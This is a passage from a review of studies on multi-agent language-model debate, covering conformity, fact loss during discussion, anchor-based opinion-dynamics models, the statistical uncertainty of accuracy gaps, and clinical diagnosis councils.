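In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked initial majorities across a wider range of tasks, including financial questions, ethical judgements and questions that need several pieces of evidence. The initial majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and the panel recovered in about a third of those. When the initial majority was right, the panel lost the correct answer 9% of the time. Because wrong majorities were so common, recoveries far outnumbered losses, at 20.7% of all debates compared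 with 3.6%.

Those figures favour debate, but peer exchange may not explain them, because the experiments had no reflection control and some of the systems had search tools or a supervising agent. Recovery also ranged from 11% of wrong majorities on the ethical judgements to 61% on medical questions. Agents in a correct minority had less success, changing the panel's answer in 5.8% of all debates and failing to do so in 13.5%.

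Pitre and colleagues also labelled the errors in the debates. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, while premature consensus appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones. This suggests that successful and failed panels differed more in whether they corrected their mistakes than in the mistakes they made. The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because a language model assigned the labels. The comparison may also be uneven because the categories came from debates already known to have failed, whereas successful debates were labelled without access to the outcome.

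### Changing the pressure to agree

Comparing debates that end in agreement with debates that end in disagreement can't show how agreement affects accuracy, because the questions differ. For example, a panel might answer 100 questions, 60 of them so easy that every agent answers correctly at once. On the other 40, the agents disagree and the majority is right half the time. Agreement is then strongly correlated with correctness, because all 60 unanimous answers are right, compared with only 20 of the 40 contested ones. If an instruction made every dissenter join the majority, the panel would still be right on 80 questions, but 40 more of its answers would be unanimous, 20 of them wrong.

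An experiment can separate these effects by changing the pressure to agree while keeping the questions, models and procedure the same. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, did this by adding a description of the agents' relationships to their instructions. In one set of conditions, the description gave each pair of agents an "influence" score, where 1 meant that they follow each other's lead and −1 meant that they act as contrarians.

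A panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and Mixtral 8x22B answered 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and revised its answers twice. The first three rows of the table show shares of all questions on which the agents initially disagreed. Each of the last two rows shows a share of the type of 2–1 split named in that row.

| Outcome | Contrarian relations | Follow-the-lead relations |
|---|---|---|
| Any consensus | 33.8% | 76.9% |
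| Correct consensus | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Wrong consensus | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Wrong majority became correct consensus | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Correct majority became wrong consensus | 2.8% | 1.9% |

For every 100 initially contested questions, the stronger pressure produced about 43 more agreements, 22 of them correct and 21 wrong. The share of agreements that were correct therefore fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. Correct majorities were not overturned more often, so the extra wrong agreements must have come mostly from dissenters joining wrong majorities or from panels that began with three different answers. The pressure had no clear effect on how often panels corrected wrong majorities, with an estimated change of 0.4 points, plus or minus about five.

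These results show that telling agents to follow one another can produce wrong agreement, which a correlation between agreement and error could not show. They do not show that the instruction lowers accuracy. Panels were more accurate with follow-the-lead relations than with contrarian ones, perhaps because contrarian agents also reject correct answers. A better baseline is a panel with no description of relationships. Shen and colleagues made that comparison for two teams, two tests and three kinds of relationship (influence, trust and attitude). Accuracy was lower with fully positive relationships than with no description in ten of the twelve cases, equal in one and higher in one.

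The description was already in the prompt when agents gave their first answers, so the manipulation could also have changed which questions were contested at the start. Consensus still increased when the prompt was changed. On 100 questions, the increase was 32 points with the original wording, 40 with a paraphrase and 43 with the statements in a different order. But in a team of three small GPT models, consensus on questions with correct answers rose in only one of six comparisons.

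### Replaying human discussions

People also conform, so agents might be no more likely to agree with each other than people in a group are. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared the two on the Wason card task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is every vowel and every odd number, because only those cards could break the rule.

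Shao replayed 100 human discussions from a public collection, using one agent for each participant. Each agent started with the answer its participant had given before the discussion. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either an ordinary chat mode or a reasoning mode.

In 24.0% of the human groups, all members ended with the same answer. This underestimates how often people agree after talking, because about a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and a silent member's initial answer could prevent consensus. Of the 45 groups where everyone posted, 51.1% reached consensus. Agents replaying those groups reached it 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

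Shao adopted this fairer comparison after seeing the results, which weakens it as a test. But a second comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, produced almost the same gaps. The agents also agreed just as often when Shao stopped the program from ending discussions at the first sign of consensus.

The disguised version of the task kept the same logic but replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, so the models could no longer rely on remembering the well-known answer.

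| | Consensus on the right answer | Consensus on a wrong answer | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups, familiar task | 11.0% | 13.0% | 76.0% |
| Chat mode, familiar task | 54.0% | 32.0% | 14.0% |
| Reasoning mode, familiar task | 84.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Chat mode, disguised task | 36.7% | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Reasoning mode, disguised task | 24.7% | 74.0% | 1.3% |

The human figures cover all 100 groups, including those with silent members. In reasoning mode, the agents agreed in 96% of groups on the familiar task and almost 99% on the disguised one, but only 25% of the agreements on the disguised task were correct, compared with 88% on the familiar one.

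To find out how much of the agreement came from the exchange, Shao repeated the familiar task with the peers' messages hidden. In chat mode, 31.0% of groups agreed when the messages were hidden and 87.0% when they were visible, while the share agreeing on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% to 32.0%. In reasoning mode, 91.0% of groups agreed when the messages were hidden, all on the correct answer. When the messages were visible, every group agreed, but 11.7% agreed on a wrong answer.

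Shao did not run this control on the disguised task, so the 74% wrong consensus there may have arisen because copies of one model independently made the same mistake. The disguised rule is also less natural than the original, which may have made the task harder in other ways.

### Facts that disappear during discussion

Agents may also come to agree because the facts that divided them have dropped out of the discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Deliberative Illusion* with 710 moral dilemmas from an online forum and 1,044 issues from news articles. GPT-5 split the background of each case into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if leaving it out could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no.

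Before the discussion, the agents' responses together contained essentially all the critical facts. After three rounds, between 21.7% and 72.4% of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's response, depending on the model, the type of case and which responses each agent could read. The agents' positions became more alike over the same rounds.

Some facts are normally lost when a text is rewritten several times, so Wan and colleagues also had agents write three rounds without seeing one another's responses. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of the critical facts in this control and 67.8% in full discussion. Exchanging responses therefore accounts for most of the loss.

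Because a summary can leave out facts and still be fair, GPT-5 judged whether the facts remaining in any agent's response would support a misleading account of the case. The share of cases in which they did rose from 31.0% after the first round to 64.5% after the third for the moral dilemmas, and from 33.9% to 58.4% for the news issues. These figures depend on GPT-5's judgement of what is misleading, and human annotators agreed only moderately on the related question of which facts were critical.

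Wan and colleagues also gave panels less controversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when it had all the facts. The panels judged 19.2% of them wrongly. Panels couldn't improve on the single model in these cases, and some errors might have appeared even if the same model had answered again, so the result doesn't mean that discussion reverses a fifth of correct judgements.

Agents told to be stubborn kept more varied positions, but their responses retained about as many facts as other agents' responses. A panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 59.8% of the critical news facts, compared with 35.7% for a panel of three GPT versions. But panels made up only of Gemini or only of Qwen retained 64.8% and 71.5%, so the mixed panel may have done better simply because two of its models drop fewer facts.

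The answers the panels agreed on also suggest little independent judgement. Although the agents had started with assigned positions, in 59% to 76% of cases the panel's final majority matched the answer its underlying model gave when asked directly. On a yes-or-no question, chance alone would produce a match 50% of the time.

### Agreement as a signal and as a cause

A unanimous answer may still be more likely to be right than a contested one. Easy questions produce both agreement and correct answers, and these experiments don't rule out using agreement to recognise such questions. That makes agreement a useful signal of accuracy. But getting models to agree more won't necessarily make their answers more accurate, and it can make the signal less reliable.

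Shao's control shows that an exchange can increase the number of correct agreements and still make each agreement less likely to be correct. In chat mode, 26.3% of all groups agreed on the right answer without seeing peers, and 55.0% did after an exchange, but the share of agreements that were correct fell from 85% to 63%. In reasoning mode, that share fell from 100% to 88%.

Agreement in round 0 is therefore a better guide to how far to trust an answer than agreement after a debate, though fewer panels will agree that early. Even before a debate, agents may be wrong on the same questions. If three agents were each wrong on a quarter of questions and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 1.6%. In the reflection control of Batra and colleagues, Llama agents that never saw one another's answers were unanimously wrong on 11.8%.

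Pitre and colleagues found that agents become more confident during a debate even when their answers are wrong. They recommend against relying on stated confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to end the debate.

Another approach is to judge a debate by how its members reached agreement. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose several measures, one of which, "balance", penalises sudden convergence:

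balance = (1 − largest convergence in one round / total convergence) × (1 − reversals / (*T* − 2))

*T* is the number of rounds, and a reversal is a change from converging to diverging or back. If the spread of opinions falls from 1.0 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0 over four rounds, the largest drop is 0.8 of the total drop and the balance is 0.2. If the spread falls more steadily, from 1.0 to 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the balance is 0.6.

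The study found that, on questions with known answers, panels with better scores on its discussion measures more often gave correct final answers, especially when they had to correct an initially wrong majority. This correlation may again partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. The balance measure also gives a low score to a panel that converges at once because one agent has found a decisive argument, even though debate is supposed to work that way.

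## Movement and accuracy in three model families on a diagnosis task

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) reports how much opinions moved during debate and how accurate the final answers were for three model families on one medical diagnosis task. Llama's opinions moved most, and its panels were right least often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models that moved more tended to end up more accurate. The paper is mainly about the mathematics of how opinions move, and its data on accuracy are sparse.

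### Three agents in a ring

Pokharel and Dantu arranged three agents, all copies of one model, in a ring, so that each read only one other agent's answers. Each agent received a list of symptoms and the names of 42 diseases. It named the five most likely diseases, gave each a probability, and explained its first choice in two or three sentences. In each of five rounds, an agent saw the symptoms, its own last answer and its neighbour's, then gave a new list.

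Pokharel and Dantu used ten cases, each with a different correct disease. They ran each case three times per model with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), for a total of 30 debates per model. The three models were Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The panel's answer was the disease with the highest average probability after the last round.

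The model writes these probabilities in its answer; they are not measurements of its internal activity. An agent lists only five diseases and the other 37 count as zero, so a disease's probability can jump when it enters or leaves the list.

### Averaging rules and their limits

Researchers have long used simple averaging rules to describe how people in a group influence one another. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, present several from the 1950s to the 1990s, including two that Pokharel and Dantu test. Under the DeGroot rule, each agent moves part of the way toward its neighbour:

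new opinion = own opinion + *ε* × (neighbour's opinion − own opinion)

The number *ε*, between 0 and 1, determines how far the agent moves. Suppose two agents assign the correct disease probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, then read each other's opinions. If *ε* is 0.3, their opinions become 0.43 and 0.47.

The Friedkin–Johnsen rule adds stubbornness by mixing this result with the agent's first opinion:

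new opinion = *λ* × (DeGroot result) + (1 − *λ*) × initial opinion

With *λ* = 0.66, the two agents move only to about 0.42 and 0.48.

Neither rule can take an agent outside the range of the initial opinions. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged, so after one round both opinions are still between 0.4 and 0.5. Every later round averages numbers from that same range. *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) gives this proof for the DeGroot rule. It also works for the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, which only adds the initial opinions to the average. For opinions about several diseases at once, the equivalent of this range is the convex hull of the initial opinions, the set of all their possible weighted averages.

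In a ring, the two rules also keep the panel's answer fixed if all agents use the same *ε* and *λ*. The gaps between each agent and its neighbour add up to zero around the ring, so the agents' changes cancel out and the panel's average opinion stays the same. Pokharel and Dantu take the panel's answer from that average, so it would be the same after five rounds as in round 0. The agents could converge completely under the DeGroot rule without changing the panel's accuracy.

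### A pull toward an anchor

In many of the recorded debates, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose above the highest value that any agent had started with. Pokharel and Dantu therefore add a second pull, toward a fixed position they call the agent's anchor:

new opinion = own opinion + *α* × (neighbour's opinion − own opinion) + *β* × (anchor − own opinion)

Here *α* is the strength of the peer pull and *β* the strength of the anchor pull. If *β* is zero, this is the DeGroot rule. If the anchor is the agent's own initial opinion, it is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Any other anchor can pull opinions outside their initial range.

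The next table applies the rule once to the agents at 0.4 and 0.5, with a peer pull of 0.3 and an anchor pull of 0.34. The numbers are probabilities of the correct disease.

| | Start | Both anchors at 0.8 | Both anchors at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.400 | 0.566 | 0.328 |
| Second agent | 0.500 | 0.572 | 0.334 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.569 | 0.331 |
| Gap between the agents | 0.100 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

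For the first agent and an anchor of 0.8, the calculation is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.34 × 0.4 = 0.566. The average opinion moves by 0.119 in both cases, and the gap between the agents shrinks equally in both, so measuring only movement and convergence would not distinguish the two panels. But the agents come to favour the correct disease with anchors at 0.8 and move away from it with anchors at 0.1. After five rounds, the averages would be about 0.76 and 0.14.

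An anchor cannot be observed directly, so Pokharel and Dantu estimate it from the recorded opinions. They find the values of *α*, *β* and the anchor that best reproduce the changes from round to round. The estimate becomes unreliable when *β* is close to zero, because a weak pull toward the anchor has little effect on the opinions. Each debate also provides only five steps of data. For individual agents, the margin of error on *β* included zero in 46% of cases for Llama, 73% for Qwen and 87% for gpt-oss, so most of the paper's conclusions rest on patterns across many debates.

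### Results for the three families

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the correct disease's probability within a debate (average) | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Debates that left the initial range by more than 0.10 | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| Strength of the anchor pull (average *β*) | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Debates with anchors more than 0.10 outside the initial range | 92% | 37% | 48% |
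| Held-out fit, DeGroot rule | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Held-out fit, anchor rule | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.94 |
| Final panel accuracy | 43% | 57% | 57% |

The first row gives the difference between the highest and lowest probability assigned to the correct disease during a debate. By this measure, Llama's opinions moved two to three times as much as those of the other two families. The estimated anchor pull was about equally strong in all three families, but Llama's anchors lay much further from its initial opinions, which explains its larger movement under the fitted model.

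The difference between the families depends partly on the threshold of 0.10, which Pokharel and Dantu chose by hand. With a threshold of 0.02, about 75% of debates left the initial range in every family. The average size of the overshoot doesn't depend on a threshold, and it was also much larger for Llama (0.22) than for Qwen (0.08) or gpt-oss (0.07).

An anchor rule has more adjustable numbers than the DeGroot rule, so it will fit past data better even if no anchor exists. To check for this, Pokharel and Dantu estimated each rule from two of the three debates on a case and used it to predict the changes in the third. In the table, a held-out fit of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative number means worse than that.

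The anchor rule predicted best for eight of Llama's ten diseases, seven of Qwen's and two of gpt-oss's. For Qwen, however, its average fit was slightly below the DeGroot rule's. Its average fit of −0.94 for gpt-oss comes mostly from the COVID case, where the fit was −9.43. Without that case, the average would be almost exactly zero, still lower than the DeGroot rule's 0.14 on the same nine diseases.

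The paper gives two conflicting held-out fits of the anchor rule for Llama on the COVID case, 0.81 in the list of diseases and −0.12 in a separate worked example. The example may use a harder form of prediction that simulates the whole debate from round 0, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the lower figure is correct, Llama's average falls from 0.44 to 0.35. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the evidence for an anchor comes from Llama alone.

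### Whether the anchor is a belief

Pokharel and Dantu interpret the anchor as the model's internal belief, formed in training, but note that they have not verified this. If the anchor is such a belief, it should already shape the answers agents give alone in round 0, but Llama's estimated anchors lie far from those answers.

Mutual reinforcement could also take opinions out of the initial range. In one of Llama's COVID debates, all three agents started with similar opinions, and the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Agents that count the same evidence repeatedly can produce such a rise without any hidden belief. If each agent treats its neighbour's answer as independent evidence and multiplies its own odds by its neighbour's, as in the latent-concept model described earlier, the initial odds of 1.5 become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 after one round, a probability of 0.69. The probability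 is 0.84 after two rounds and 0.96 after three.

The paper did not compare the anchor rule with a reinforcement rule. The two would have different effects, since an anchor draws opinions to the same place wherever they start, while reinforcement strengthens whichever disease the agents favour at first. The paper also had no reflection control, so some of the movement may come from agents reconsidering alone, which models do at very different rates.

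### How a panel can move toward the right disease and still be wrong

Llama's probability for the correct disease left the initial range in 77% of debates, but its panels were right in only 43%. These figures are compatible because the first measures movement, not accuracy.

A debate counts as leaving the range if any of the three agents does so in any of the five rounds, but the panel's answer depends on the average of all three agents after the last round. If an agent's probability rises out of the range in round 2 and the rise has disappeared by round 5, the debate still counts as leaving the range, but the rise has no effect on the panel's answer. Such reversals are plausible for Llama, since Pokharel and Dantu describe its probabilities as swinging up and down.

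The correct disease can also gain probability without becoming the most probable one. Suppose the agents first give it 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. In round 2, one agent raises it to 0.40, and by the last round all three are at 0.30, with a wrong disease at 0.45. The debate went as far as 0.20 above the initial range, and the correct disease's average probability doubled, but the panel's answer is still wrong.

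In other debates, the panel may have favoured the correct disease from the start. In the COVID example, the agents gave the correct disease a probability of 0.60 before they read anything, so it already ranked first. The rise to 0.93 made them more confident but could not make their answer more accurate.

Converting the percentages into counts gives the minimum number of debates in which movement and correctness did not coincide. Llama left the initial range in 23 of 30 debates and was right in 13, so at least ten debates left the range and ended with a wrong diagnosis. For Qwen, 17 debates ended correctly and only seven left the range, so at least ten were correct without leaving it. For gpt-oss, at least nine were correct without leaving the range.

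Pokharel and Dantu first describe these departures as rises above the highest initial opinion, but their measure, an "overshoot" past the initial range, could also include falls below the lowest. If it does, some of Llama's 23 debates moved away from the correct disease, which would make its low accuracy less surprising.

### How much the accuracy gap shows

The final accuracies are based on 13, 17 and 17 correct debates out of 30. Llama's panels were therefore 13 points less accurate than the others, a difference of four debates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to calculate the uncertainty of such a gap. For two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* independent questions,

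standard error = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

With 0.433, 0.567 and 30, the standard error is about 12.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point lead for Llama to a 38-point lead for the other families, including no difference.

Even this interval is probably too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual formulas greatly understate uncertainty in small tests, and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions. The 30 debates are also not independent, because they cover only ten cases. A model that misdiagnoses a set of symptoms once is likely to do so again with another seed. Treating repeated answers to one question as separate observations makes the standard error too small (*evalci*, 2026).

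If all three debates on a case ended the same way, there would be only ten independent observations, and the interval would run from about −30 to +57 points. The right width is presumably between the two extremes. Comparing the models case by case could narrow the interval, since all the models saw the same cases and probably found some of the same ones hard. If the two models' results on the ten cases had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be about −17 to +44 points, which still includes zero. The paper doesn't report accuracy for each case, so readers can't make this comparison with the real data.

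More debates would reduce this uncertainty, but the comparison would still include only three families. Even if movement and accuracy were unrelated, the family that moves most would be the least accurate of the three a third of the time. The two families other than Llama differ little in movement and have the same accuracy, so the apparent pattern depends entirely on Llama.

The paper also reports no accuracy for round 0, so final accuracy doesn't separate the effect of the debate from how well each model diagnosed the cases at the start. Llama's large movement might have accompanied a rise in accuracy from 30% to 43% or a fall from 60% to 43%.

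The families differ in ability as well as in movement. Llama-3.1-70B is the largest of the three models but dates from 2024, while the other two are from 2025. Pokharel and Dantu also ran compressed versions of Llama and Qwen but the original version of gpt-oss. An older model might be both less certain of its diagnoses and less accurate, so its movement may not be the cause of its errors. The result also doesn't carry over to medical panels in general, since other studies of clinical panels report gains.

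Pokharel and Dantu call the dynamics "orthogonal to correctness". They mean that the anchor rule describes where opinions go, whether or not that place is correct, and that improving accuracy is a separate problem. Although "orthogonal" can mean zero correlation in statistics, they did not calculate a correlation. The worked example with anchors at 0.8 and 0.1 supports their point as a statement about the model, but it does not show whether debates with more movement end in more or fewer correct diagnoses in practice.

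### A test within one family

A better test would compare debates within one model, so that differences in ability between families cannot affect the result. It would also need to include many more cases and record the panel's answer in round 0 as well as at the end.

Movement should count changes in all 42 probabilities, whatever their direction. It should not be measured by the correct disease's probability alone, because a large rise in that probability makes a correct final answer more likely almost by definition. One measure is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities from one round to the next. If an agent shifts a probability of 0.2 from one disease to another, this measure is 0.2, regardless of which disease is correct.

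Comparing different cases would still be misleading, since difficult symptoms probably cause both more movement and more errors. Researchers can account for difficulty by giving every case its own baseline:

log-odds of a correct final answer = case baseline + *c* × (round-0 answer correct) + *d* × movement

A positive coefficient *d* means that debates with more movement end correctly more often than debates on the same case that started equally well but had less movement, and a negative *d* means that they end correctly less often. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes models of this type, which treat the baselines as random draws from a common distribution to account for the similarity between repeated answers to the same question.

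Researchers could also save one set of round-0 answers and repeat the later rounds many times from them. All differences in the outcome would then arise during the debate. To test whether movement causes the differences, they would have to change the amount of movement deliberately, for example by randomizing how strongly the prompt encourages agents to revise. They would also need a reflection control.

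Ten cases are far too few to reliably detect a 13-point difference in accuracy. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 220 independent cases per group by the usual formula, although pairing could lower that number. A preliminary analysis would take very little work, because Pokharel and Dantu stored every agent's probabilities in every round. Those records are enough to calculate round-0 accuracy and count the beneficial and harmful revisions for each family.

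### Do opinions return to the same place?

Studies of political and social topics can test the idea of an anchor more directly, because researchers usually assign the agents' initial opinions. They can start a panel on either side of a question and see whether it reaches the same opinion. These questions seldom have a correct answer, and as Qian points out, changing position on them is not necessarily an error.

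In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. The agents usually reached a consensus, but not the one that the DeGroot rule predicts from their initial opinions. With opinions sorted into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, about the same as random guessing. On bitcoin, agents that started out opposed mostly stayed opposed, while agents that started in favour could end up against it. On veganism, opinions drifted towards support. Mutual reinforcement would have strengthened the initial majority whichever side it was on, so these results fit an anchor better.

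The DeGroot rule accurately predicted how fast the agents converged, but not the answer they converged on. Disagreement halved sooner in networks with more connections, closely matching the theory.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 30 agents to estimate how much each influence contributes. The agents discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control, using models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Accounting for a shared pull of all agents toward one opinion reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. An agent's initial opinion had a weight of at most 0.04, although the prompts kept reminding agents of it. Llama was again the most extreme family, with weights of 0.004 to 0.036 for neighbours' opinions and 0.26 to 0.31 for the shared pull. Probine and colleagues caution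 that this pull may also reflect their prompts or the way their software scores opinions.

Where a model has no established view, the older rules should work better. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral question about a fictional person, "What kind of person is Noah?" Five agents with assigned attitudes discussed it for 20 rounds. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule described the opinions of four of the five models reasonably well, with Mistral Large as the exception. But the prompt told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to asking them to average. The study also measured the rule's fit on the same discussions used to estimate it.

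### Drift with and without discussion

A panel that settles near its model's usual opinion may have drifted there regardless of discussion. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, tested this with six models on the question of government subsidies for electric cars. Ten agents received short character descriptions, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, and answered the same six survey items after every round. In a control condition, they answered the survey repeatedly without writing or reading statements.

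The table shows the standard deviation of the agents' opinions, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, after 20 rounds. All groups started at 0.47. For four of the models, the no-discussion figure is calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
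| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Copies of Claude Opus 5 converged as much when they couldn't see one another's statements as when they could. GPT-4.1 agents moved apart when they couldn't see one another's statements, so exchanging statements had a larger effect on them than their movement during discussion alone would suggest.

The result changed when the characters had firm convictions. Without discussion, every agent in the five models tested stayed on its assigned side. After discussion, all the GPT-4.1 and Gemini agents were still on their assigned side, but only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents were. The same model can therefore drift by itself in one setting and only under the influence of peers in another. The diagnosis experiment measured Llama's movement only in debates, so it doesn't show how much would have happened without them.

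No single rule described all six models. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule fitted three of them best, a pull toward a common position fitted Gemini, and a pull toward the extremes fitted Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these results changed when the topic was a four-day working week. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule's good fit is hard to reconcile with the tiny weight that Probine and colleagues found for initial opinions, but the two groups used different models, prompts and measures of opinion.

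Messages can also add bias. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that each of four models distorted the opinions in its messages in a characteristic way. When agents only averaged the opinions they received, the distortions accumulated into a confident consensus that differed from the 0.50 expected in theory. When agents also held on to their initial opinions, the final error was small.

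### When the model's own view is right

Drift toward the model's own view improves accuracy only when that view is correct. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) come closest to testing this in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, because some of their twelve topics have a factual basis. They had pairs of agents from six models discuss statements such as "The earth is flat" and "Vaccinations are necessary for public health", starting from every combination of five levels of agreement.

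On each topic, the pairs usually moved toward the same position, mostly within the first round. This position was generally similar to the answer the model gave when it had no assigned opinion. In all six models, the pull toward this position explained more of the opinion changes by itself than any other influence did, although in GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4.1-fast, the two most capable models, the other agent's effect tended to be at least as strong. On topics with a scientific consensus, the position was close to that consensus, so an agent assigned to deny the need for vaccination would tend to become more accurate as it moved, whatever its partner argued.

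Brockers and colleagues then changed the model's own view by training five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement that the issue is important. In the version trained on strong disagreement, opinions drifted toward a position that rejects the consensus, which did not happen in any of the models without this training. The experiment corresponds to moving the anchor from 0.8 to 0.1 in the worked example, although it covers only one model and one topic.

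## Clinical panels that report gains

The three-family diagnosis experiment does not establish whether debate improved the diagnoses. Several other medical studies report that panels diagnose more accurately than single models. But Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Consilium* that a medical panel usually differs from a single model in several ways at once. It generates more answers, reads longer inputs, uses different prompts and often has a supervisor. Any of these differences could raise accuracy even if the agents did not influence one another.

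MDAgents, a system from 2024, estimates how complex a medical question is and assigns it to one model or a group accordingly. Bokov and colleagues note that results from its group mode do not isolate the effect of interaction between models, because the whole procedure changes with the complexity of the question.

### Ophthalmology councils

In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) tested three councils of four models each on 100 vignettes, short written cases each with one eye disease as the diagnosis. One council had flagship commercial models (Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro), another had faster commercial models, and the third had open models.

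Each of the four members first wrote a diagnosis, four alternatives and five steps for managing the patient. Each then reviewed and ranked all four anonymised answers, including its own. One member, the chair, then read the case, the answers and the reviews, and wrote the council's answer. This took nine model calls per case. No member revised its own answer, so the procedure was not a debate in the sense used so far.

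Claude Opus 4.6, which was not on any council, compared the diagnoses with those of the experts who had written the cases.

| Council | Members' average | Council | Gain in points (95% interval) | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 90.8% | 95% | 4.25 (0.45 to 8.05) | 95% |
| Fast | 86.5% | 96% | 9.50 (5.31 to 13.59) | 95% |
| Open | 83.2% | 91% | 7.75 (4.17 to 11.33) | 92% |

The councils were clearly more accurate than their average member, and the gains were slightly larger with a second judge model. But the members' average is the accuracy expected from picking one at random, and the study does not compare the councils with a simple vote of the same four models. On general benchmarks, voting produces most or all of the gain that debate does.

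Given the members' individual scores, a majority vote with ties broken at random would be right 97.7% of the time for the flagship models, 95.6% for the fast ones and 92.9% for the open ones if their errors were independent. Real errors overlap, which usually makes a vote less accurate than this. Still, pooling four answers without any review or discussion could produce gains as large as the councils'.

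Results in the study's supplement suggest that the gain may also come from the chair identifying the strongest member's answer and mostly adopting it. The flagship council was right on all 94 vignettes that GPT-5.2 Pro had diagnosed correctly, and on one more. The fast council was right on all 95 that GPT-5.2 had diagnosed correctly, and on one more. The open council's record differed from that of its best member, Kimi K2, on only three vignettes. Such a chair would be useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best, but it doesn't require any member to change its answer. Scoring the members' top-ranked answer before the chair wrote anything would show how much the ranking alone achieves.

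Misaghi and colleagues also compare each member's diagnosis with the council's. In the 1,200 comparisons, the council was right where the member was wrong 103 times and wrong where the member was right 17 times. A majority vote would also produce such differences whenever it overruled a dissenter, so these counts don't necessarily measure beneficial and harmful revisions. On at least two of the five vignettes that the flagship council got wrong, both Gemini and Grok had given the correct diagnosis.

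Treatment advice improved more than diagnoses did. The judge found potential harm in 10% of the flagship council's answers, compared with 22.5% of its members' answers. For the fast models the figures were 16% and 31.8%, and for the open models 22% and 38.5%. A chair can combine steps from several treatment plans, which a vote on the diagnosis cannot do. But GPT-5.2 alone gave potentially harmful answers in 9% of cases, fewer than the council it belonged to. The harm figures are less certain than the diagnostic ones, since the two judge models agreed on the presence of harm in 82% of responses and on the correctness of the diagnosis in 97%.

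### Specialists who test their diagnoses

The panel that You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, describe is closer to an ordinary debate, because its specialists read one another's views and can change their diagnoses. One model plays all the roles. It first selects up to five relevant specialists and lists three candidate diagnoses. Each specialist then tests the candidates by editing the case, for example by changing "fever present" to "no fever", and observing how the model's confidence responds:

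probability gap = | P(diagnosis given the original case) − P(new diagnosis given the edited case) |

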